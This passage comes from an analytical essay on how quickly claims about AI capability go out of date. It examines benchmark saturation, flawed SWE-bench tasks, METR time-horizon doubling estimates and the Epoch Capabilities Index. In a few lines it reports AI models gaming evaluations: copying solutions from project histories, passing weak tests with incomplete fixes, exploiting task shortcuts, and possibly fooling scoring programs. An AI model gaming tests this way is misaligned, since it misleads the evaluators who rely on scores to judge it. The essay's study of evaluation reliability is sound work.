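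OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but the recommendation lasted less than a year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated pipeline and a researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%. Some of these faults raise scores rather than lowering them, because weak tests let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI may have had an interest in the result, since its GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% in June against 80.3% for Mythos 5. But an audit from outside OpenAI, described in *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects'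 records of past changes.

Problems with a benchmark are easier to miss than a new high score. Someone who checks an old claim only by looking for a higher score will see nothing wrong if there isn't one, even though the old score no longer supports the claim. Contamination makes scores less reliable for models that saw the tasks in training, so earlier results may still be sound, but faulty tests distorted the scores from the start.

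### What a saturated benchmark can still show

When a benchmark saturates, its makers or their competitors usually build a harder one. MMLU-Pro followed MMLU, for example, and ARC-AGI is now in its third version. According to Epoch AI, reasoning benchmarks can no longer be built from text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do better than AI within several hours. A new benchmark has to give up at least one of these features, which makes it slower and more expensive to build. METR's task suite has a related problem, since it cannot reliably measure the longest time horizons.

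Epoch AI's example of a newer kind of test shows models a photograph of labelled furniture parts. Models have to find the step in the assembly instructions that first uses each part, and the best ones were right about 40% of the time. Such tests may not stay informative for long. On a benchmark of how well models keep track of very long inputs, all scores were below 40% until Claude Mythos reached 80%.

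Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, argue against retiring saturated benchmarks, because accuracy is only one of the things a benchmark can measure. Their example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce a scientific paper's result from its code and data. When agents began to score near the maximum, the team read their logs and found 15 errors in the tasks and 20 tasks with shortcuts. Weaker agents had seldom got far enough to encounter these problems. The team corrected the benchmark and added ten tasks, for a total of 39. The corrected version was also saturated, with the best agent solving every task and several others missing only one.

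The agents still differed in other ways. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on a high reasoning setting both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less to run. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds (the software that supplies a model's tools and manages its steps), but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 on a medium setting scored 51.3% with one scaffold and 94.9% with another. In repeated runs, five of the agents passed 93% of the time on average but rated their confidence at only 32%, and those ratings did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

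Nadgir and colleagues also tested whether an agent helps people with this kind of work, which a score of 97% doesn't show. Five participants tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. The sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long, and five of those 25 reached the three-hour limit. The trial was small, the participants were members of the research team, and they had no verified answers for most results.

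The objection is right about the tasks, but it is a much weaker defence of the old scores. Nadgir and colleagues learned nearly everything from new runs, a close reading of the logs or a new experiment, while the leaderboard alone showed a tie. Some of the new findings will also go out of date, since the cost comparison uses prices from the day of each run. A saturated score on a sound test does support one lasting claim, that some AI system has done these tasks.

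### How developers' choices break comparisons

Comparing models over time requires giving old and new models the same test, but developers choose which scores to announce, and their selection keeps changing. Baack and colleagues collected the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks highlighted in these announcements, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% for only one model. Even the most popular, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. About 72% of the benchmarks were no more than three years old, so many have no scores for older models unless someone goes back and runs the test on them.

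When a developer stops reporting scores on a benchmark, readers of its announcements can no longer follow its models on that test. For example, R&D World's table for June 2026 has no SWE-bench Verified score for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI had stopped reporting it. OpenAI had good reasons, but other omissions may have less to do with the benchmark's quality. Developers have an incentive to highlight the tests on which a new model does well, so a record pieced together from announcements may exaggerate progress. Baack and colleagues did not measure this effect. They also cannot tell whether the selection of benchmarks is becoming more fragmented, because their data cover a single year and leave out the longer technical documents in which developers may report more scores.

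Developers seem to keep citing benchmarks with known faults. More than 60% of the mentions of Humanity's Last Exam came after FutureHouse published its criticism of the answer key. Developers also describe the same test in different ways. Only 53.7% of the announcements presented LiveCodeBench as a test of coding, while others used it as evidence of reasoning or agentic skill, so two claims about "reasoning" may rest on quite different tasks.

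Scores under the same name may not be comparable either. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and its later models on all 500. Leaving out 23 tasks could in theory change a score by up to 4.6 points, more than many of the gaps between leading models, though Epoch AI found that its own exclusion of 16 tasks made almost no difference to one model's result. The set-up had a much larger effect. Scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its tools, test environments and limits on how much text a model could use. It re-ran key models and now shows only the new results by default, because combining old and new results in one chart would have made improvements in the tools look like improvements in the models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is one response to the wider problem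 of comparing scores, but it still needs enough models to have been tested on more than one of the same benchmarks.

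## How fast is the task length that AI can handle doubling?

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum, unlike a percentage score, so it can in principle track progress for longer than an ordinary benchmark. METR first estimated a doubling time of about seven months, and its estimates have varied since. Those from January 2026 range from 89 to 196 days, depending on which models and tasks are included, and the figure reported in November 2026 is about 3.6 months.

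### From timed tasks to a doubling time

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR said it measured task length because AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a typical task gets about four attempts. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours (the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4), while the ordinary average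 is two hours and 20 minutes.

The model then makes six attempts at each task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's reviewers check suspicious attempts, in case the model fooled the scoring program instead of doing the task.

Next, METR fits a logistic curve for each model:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, α rises with the model's ability, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 0.5, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). For example, if α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% time horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. This model would have a 66% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 24% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 80% time horizon would be 26 minutes.

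METR plots the time horizons of successive record-holding models against their release dates, on a scale where each doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The doubling time is the number of days the line takes to rise by one doubling. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate the time horizons, so the method does not force the points into a straight line. A straight line on this scale is an exponential trend, and in March 2025 METR found that it fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. That comparison covers only models released by then.

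### How the estimate has changed

METR's first estimate covered models from 2019 to early 2025. Estimates covering shorter periods soon gave shorter doubling times. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

In January 2026 METR released a larger set of tasks, with 228 instead of 170. It added 73, removed 15 and revised another 53, often because the description was confusing or the scoring had errors. METR then estimated the doubling time for three periods, with the old tasks and with the new ones. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, where METR gave them.

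| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old results for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 89-day and original seven-month doubling times are based on different models and different tasks. The estimated pace is 2.2 times as fast with a doubling time of 89 days on the new tasks as with 196 days on the old ones. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2019 accounts for a factor of 1.8, and changing the tasks accounts for a factor of 1.23. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the difference comes from the choice of period and one-quarter from the tasks.

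The new tasks made the trend line steeper because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. From the first version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon grew 54-fold on the old tasks and 91-fold on the new ones, or 5.7 and 6.5 doublings over the same period. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

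METR also changed the software that runs its tests, but this had little effect. When it ran three models on the new tasks with both the old and new software, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old and 119 with the new, and the other two models' time horizons each changed by about a minute.

The estimate of the doubling time since 2019 looks more stable than it is. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, partly because that would have required major changes to the software that supplies their tools. Instead, it combined the old results for these models with new results for later ones, so the new tasks could affect only the later part of the trend line. The combined line also fits its data points slightly less well than the original line did.

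In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's estimates again, with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 but longer than the estimate for models since 2024. Whether it means faster or slower progress therefore depends on the period it covers. The new tasks may also have changed the estimate, as the last set did.

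In their press coverage, Newsroom America and Faisal both write that the original chart showed task length doubling about every four months, but the original estimate was seven months. A reader who compares four months with 3.6 months would conclude that the pace has barely changed since 2025.

### Has progress really sped up?

The best evidence of acceleration in METR's own data is the change within each column of the January table. On the old tasks alone, the doubling time falls from 165 days for models since 2023 to 109 days for models since 2024, which a change of tasks cannot explain. But the later period contains few record-holding models, and METR gave no confidence interval for its doubling time. A trend line that starts just before a run of strong releases will also be steep, so an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing the results can easily exaggerate a change of pace.

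Other measures give some support. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on several metrics and found it on three, but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The WeirdML data cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change. The three metrics that sped up focus heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in these subjects automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose quality is harder to check.

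The pace of progress may have increased again in late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have since advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The finding is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not time horizons. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

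I think the acceleration in software work since about 2024 is probably real, because it appears on a fixed set of METR's tasks and on other measures of programming. Its size is much less certain. The 2.2-fold increase in the January table overstates the acceleration, because part of the increase comes from new tasks.

### Why the 16-hour limit mattered

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, and its longest took about 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

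Strong models soon reached this thinly covered range. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours in METR's data. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate from the data how much longer a task would have to be for the model to fail half the time.

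METR's warning in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable was therefore about the tasks, not the models. The November suite can measure longer time horizons because it includes tasks that should take people far longer. It also includes more open-ended tasks, and models showed weaker judgement on some of these. The highest figures probably now depend even more on estimates of how long people would take, because paying several experts to spend a week or more on the same task is expensive.

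### How long a ceiling claim lasts

A doubling time can be turned into an expiry date for a ceiling claim about task length. Suppose that the best time horizon today is H and doubles every T days. After t days it will be H × 2^(t/T). If the claim sets a limit of m times today's time horizon, it expires when 2^(t/T) = m, which gives:

t = T × log₂(m)

The time a claim lasts grows with the logarithm of the improvement it leaves room for, so a claim that leaves room for a tenfold improvement lasts only 3.3 times as long as one that leaves room for a twofold improvement.

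One example is the claim "no model has a time horizon of 16 hours", made when Opus 4.5 held the record. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, and 16 hours is 960 minutes, three times as long, so m is 3 and log₂(m) is 1.585. The middle column of the table gives the result for each doubling time. The other two columns give the results when starting from 170 and 729 minutes, the ends of Opus 4.5's confidence interval.

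| Doubling time | Starting from 170 minutes | Starting from 320 minutes | Starting from 729 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 490 days | 311 days | 78 days |
| 131 days | 327 days | 208 days | 52 days |
| 89 days | 222 days | 141 days | 35 days |

METR added Opus 4.5 to its results on 19 December 2025. Counted from that day, the claim would have expired on 26 October, 15 July or 9 May 2026, depending on the doubling time. METR added both the early Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-hour warning on 8 May. The timing suggests that the new model measured at least about 16 hours. If so, the claim lasted around 140 days, though the warning means that METR's tasks could not firmly confirm this.

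The near-perfect match with the 89-day doubling time is partly luck. METR fits its trend to release dates, but the dates used here are when it published results, and it does not test every leading model. The starting point was also very uncertain. As the table shows, going from one end of Opus 4.5's interval to the other changes the expiry date more than going from the fastest doubling time to the slowest. If the estimate of today's time horizon is off by a factor of two, the expiry date shifts by one doubling time.

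The record also rises in jumps, not smoothly as the formula assumes. Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and raised the record by 1.17 doublings. At 89 days per doubling, the trend would have produced about 0.85 doublings in that time. A ceiling claim can therefore become false earlier than predicted if a release lands above the trend, or later if the next release is late.

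If progress speeds up, claims that set distant limits on what AI can do will have their lifespans shortened the most. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. AI would then reach a limit at eight times today's time horizon, three doublings away, in 2.7 times the current doubling time instead of three. It would reach a limit at 128 times today's horizon, seven doublings away, in 5.2 times the current doubling time instead of seven.

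How long a claim stays true also depends on its wording. "No model can complete a 16-hour task" is likely to become false much sooner than "no model has a 16-hour time horizon", because a model with a five-hour time horizon may well complete a 16-hour task occasionally. A claim about reliable performance lasts longer. On the invented curve above, the 80% time horizon is about one-fifth of the 50% time horizon, so it takes another 2.3 doublings to reach the same task length, or about ten months at 131 days per doubling. METR reports that the 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the same doubling time is a reasonable guide to both.

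### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Forecasts also go out of date when the pace of progress changes. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how long the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would be by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 held the record then, at about five hours. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster than that trend, Cotra chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

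Cotra's median forecast implied growth from 320 minutes to 24 hours in the 351 days left in the year, which is 2.17 doublings, or one every 162 days. On 20 February, 37 days after the forecast, METR published a new record of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Reaching 12 hours took more than half of the doublings that the forecast implied for the whole year.

On 5 March, 50 days after making the forecast, Cotra wrote that it felt "much too conservative". No model's time horizon had yet passed 24 hours, but Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of 2026, if anyone could measure it. Growing from 12 hours to 100 by then would require a doubling every 98 days.

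Cotra's revised forecast may have been too high. If the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra in November means a time horizon of about 40 hours, the result was at the 80th percentile of the January forecast and well below 100 hours, with six weeks of the year left. The comparison is rough because the November tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind. Still, going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in the 336 days between METR's two publications is a doubling every 116 days, close to the reported 3.6 months. That pace is faster than Cotra's first forecast assumed and slower than the second did.

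### Objections to the measure

Critics of the chart often start with its wide confidence intervals. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval is more than four times the lower end. Longer tasks narrowed the interval, whose upper end was 4.4 times the central estimate on the old task suite and is 2.3 times on the new one. More attempts at the same tasks would help much less. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Six attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than six separate tasks would.

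The doubling time is more precise than the time horizons because many errors affect all models alike. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's time horizon would double, but the doubling time would stay the same. The confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days, is much narrower in proportion than the one for Opus 4.5's time horizon.

The human times may be inaccurate for several reasons. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays the people it times $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for succeeding and for being the fastest, which pushes the times down. Leaving out failed attempts also lowers the times, since the people who fail might have needed much longer. However, METR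 thinks its times are probably too long for professionals who already know the project, because its contractors start with little background.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much these doubts matter. Counting failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

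That is reassuring for claims about the trend, but less so for a ceiling claim about work in general. An error that affects all tasks equally cancels out if the claim concerns METR's own scale, because the limit shifts too, but it remains if the claim concerns jobs that would take an ordinary professional 16 hours. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 89 days per doubling it would move the expiry date by about 107 days.

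ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for easy ones, and METR would be understating recent models' time horizons more than older models'. Time horizons would then be doubling faster than the chart shows.

METR checked its own statistical choices and found that they moderately affected its time horizon estimates. In a March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, it reported that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% time horizons by 10–15%. It also thought that 80% time horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but could not rule out an increase of anywhere from zero to 50%.

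Nguyen and Fithian question a more basic assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models with a spline, a flexible curve whose steepness can vary. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range were about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

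To check that the spline was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly held back about a fifth of the task families and used the rest to predict the results on them. The spline did better than the straight line on all 12 scoring measures, though not always by a clear margin. Much of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of which date from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same success curves.

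Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates almost exactly matched METR's time horizons. METR's line may therefore be a good measure of how fast ability is growing, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

But the expiry formula needs those labels, because a ceiling claim states a length of time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why human time and difficulty should have the same relationship for tasks longer than those in the suite. Suppose ability keeps growing at the same pace, but each doubling of task length beyond 30 hours adds only half the usual difficulty. A ceiling claim in that range would then expire in half the time the formula gives, or in twice that time if each doubling added twice the usual difficulty.

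### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR rates each task on 16 kinds of "messiness", and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives the average score as 3.2, with no task above 8. METR found that AI agents did worse on the messier tasks. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

If time horizons in another field are lower but grow at the same rate, the formula still works with a different starting point. For example, the 40- to 100-fold gap between visual computer use and software is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, visual computer use would take about two years to catch up with the level software had reached. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, so this is a reasonable first guess.

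In some fields, though, how long a task takes a human hardly predicts whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own work on video understanding, which found a low correlation, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little for such work, so the formula cannot predict when a claim about the limits of AI will go out of date.

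Growth may also be slower in everyday use. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's scale with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For 1 September 2026, Naam puts the best 80% time horizon on METR's scale at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times the figure for work inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam reconstructed the 26.7 hours from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it is not a METR measurement. The ratios drop to 33 and 41 when Naam compares the same models on METR's scale and in the company data.

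Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's chart would suggest. Four months is a short period, and the result depends on the same reconstruction. If it holds up, the growth rate will need correcting as well as the starting point, and ceiling claims about everyday work will last longer than METR's doubling time implies.

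## How quickly do leading models replace one another?

Claims about "the best AI" go out of date in steps, when new models come out. A leading model can lose its place in three ways. Another model can take the record on a scale of capability, which makes rankings out of date. The leading model's developer can release a successor, which draws users away from the model that researchers tested. The developer can also withdraw the model, which stops anyone from repeating the test.

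### What a point on the ECI means

Tracking when models set new records over several years requires a scale that lasts that long. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many of them into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

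s = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capability and difficulty values together, so a model rates highly if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Two models with no benchmarks in common can be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a capability score.

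Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. A 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. According to Epoch AI, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index came out, though that relationship may have changed since.

### The gap between records

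Epoch AI lists every model that had the highest ECI score when it was released, as of 1 September 2026. The table starts in September 2024 with o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gaps and gains are calculated from Epoch AI's dates and scores.

| Record-setting model | Release date | Days since previous record | ECI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
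| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | – | 136.64 | – |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 96 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 104 | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 55 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 58 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 61 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 42 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
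| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 23 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 28 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 49 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 47 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

The median gap between one leading model and the next is 52 days. A claim about which model is most capable will therefore typically be out of date in less than two months, and sooner if that model has already led for a few weeks.

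Most of these gains were small. The median is about 2.2 points, which would lengthen the time horizon by roughly a third at 5 points per doubling. Three of the 12 gains were below one point, whereas the 90% interval around Fable 5's score is 6.5 points wide (159.3 to 165.8). Leaving out those three records raises the median gap between records only to 56 days, but some models then lead for much longer, such as o3, which would have led for 113 days instead of 55.

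Rankings can also change without a new model release. An earlier edition of Epoch AI's data put Gemini 3 Pro two points ahead of GPT-5.2. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point, presumably because more benchmark results had been added.

The list can't be extended exactly to November 2026 without the newer scores. Fable 5 still held the record on 1 September, after 84 days. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out in the first half of September. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names the two models in its title as the leaders on the ECI. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If it was the first model to beat Fable 5, the record stood for 153 days and the median gap rises to 55 days. The median is the same if Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each set a record before Fable 5.2 did.

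Other scales have different record-holders. No Claude Opus model from Opus 4 to Opus 5 led the ECI, yet Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both held the record for time horizon. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62 on its Intelligence Index, whereas the ECI has Fable 5 slightly ahead. Fable 5.1 first scored 66 on the Intelligence Index, then 53 after Artificial Analysis changed two of the benchmarks in it. Somebody who compared the two scores without noticing the change to the index would think that Fable 5.1 had become much worse.

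### Has the pace changed?

Epoch AI fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the earlier non-reasoning models. The first rises by 14 points a year and the second by 6. If the time horizon doubles with every 5 points, it doubles every 130 days at the first rate and every 304 days at the second. The 130-day figure nearly matches METR's 131 days for models since 2023, but the 5-point conversion came from comparing the two measures, so the match is weak evidence that either is right.

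Reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so comparing the two lines partly means comparing two periods. Its earlier analysis, which did not separate models by type, put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. That date is imprecise, but other changes in training may have contributed.

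The newer line is straight, so the pace across all developers was steady from September 2024 to June 2026. But METR found in a November 2026 assessment that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the assessment, for which METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

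The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that AECI follows Epoch AI's method but adds results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. On AECI, Anthropic's pace of improvement since October 2025 was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last result may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

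The choice of tests could matter too. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, while progress in mathematics drives more of the ECI at the top end. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic also cut its set of tests from 25 evaluations for earlier launches to 11 for Opus 4.8, and that the scores of all the models on the chart shifted slightly.

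Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. Anthropic's best score rose by 20.4 points in the 578 days from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 12.9 points a year. It rose by another 15.6 points in the 253 days from Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5, or 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. But Anthropic had not yet beaten Fable 5's score by 1 September, and extending the second period to that date lowers the ratio to 1.3. Some of the gain in the second period was catching up, because Sonnet 4.5 came out three points behind GPT-5.

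A one-off jump makes many claims stale at once, while a lasting increase in pace shortens the life of every later claim. Mowshowitz says that the public models alone could support the idea of a single jump with the Mythos models, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Both readings include a faster pace after the jump, so they mostly disagree about how much faster.

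Readers can't settle how large the speed-up at Anthropic is, because the company redacted most of the key evidence. METR was allowed to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times seems about as precise as the evidence allows, and it applies to one company and to tasks with clear answers. In *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Scripps News gives the broader summary that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

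METR's access also shows that "current systems" can mean only public models or can include those developers haven't released. The November time horizons from Kinniment and colleagues cover only public models. A claim that no current model can do something may be true of all public models even if a developer already has an unreleased model that can do it.

### Successors in the same family

For people who use one company's products, the next model from that company matters more than the overall record. Epoch AI lists seven Claude Opus models released between May 2025 and July 2026, a median of 72 days apart. The median is 77 days for OpenAI's main line from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, excluding the specialised Codex model. The overall record is broken more often than either line gets a new model because several companies compete for it.

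A study of a specific model therefore has ten or eleven weeks, on average, before a newer model in the same line comes out. This is less serious than it sounds, because the newer model isn't always much better. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.6 points lower on the ECI than the March version, though the difference is within the margin of error.

### Withdrawn models and changed products

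Once a developer withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun it to find out whether a new result comes from a better model or a different test. When METR introduced its larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

A model can be withdrawn soon after it takes the lead. Soon after Fable 5 took the ECI record in June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to it and to Claude Mythos 5 following a US government directive, the technology news site ProPakistani reported. For a time, outsiders could not retest the highest-scoring model on the list.

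Models can also change while keeping their names. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and the second scored 4.3 points higher on the ECI. That is about twice the median gain when a model sets a new record. If a paper reports on "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" without a version or date, readers can't tell which of two quite different models it tested.

Some products mix models, as Fable does when its safeguards pass a request to an Opus model. In Artificial Analysis's test of Fable 5.1, Opus models produced about 4% of the output across the whole index, but their share would be much larger in a test made up of security or biology questions. Two products can also share one underlying model, as Claude Fable and Claude Mythos do, with different safeguards. A refusal by Fable may therefore reflect Anthropic's policy for the public product rather than the model's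 capabilities.

A tester who reruns an old study on a product with the same name may therefore be testing a different system. If the result differs, it is hard to tell whether the original finding was wrong or the product has changed.

### Testing falls behind releases

METR says measuring one model's time horizon takes at least one to two weeks. The test runs should take about a day, but equipment fails, tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check suspicious runs. For open models, METR must first find a host that runs the model properly and keeps none of the data, because some of its tasks are private.

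Publication often takes longer than the minimum. METR took between 13 and 77 days after release to publish time horizons for eight models released between November 2025 and March 2026, with a median of about a month, according to its update log and Epoch AI's release dates. The longest delay was for Gemini 3 Pro, which held the ECI record for only 23 days. When METR published the model's time horizon on 3 February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had been ahead of it on the ECI for nearly eight weeks. GPT-5.3 Codex took the record two days later.

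Early access can remove most of the delay. METR added GPT-5 to its page the day before the release date Epoch AI lists for the model, and Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 before launch. But early access depends on the developer's cooperation.

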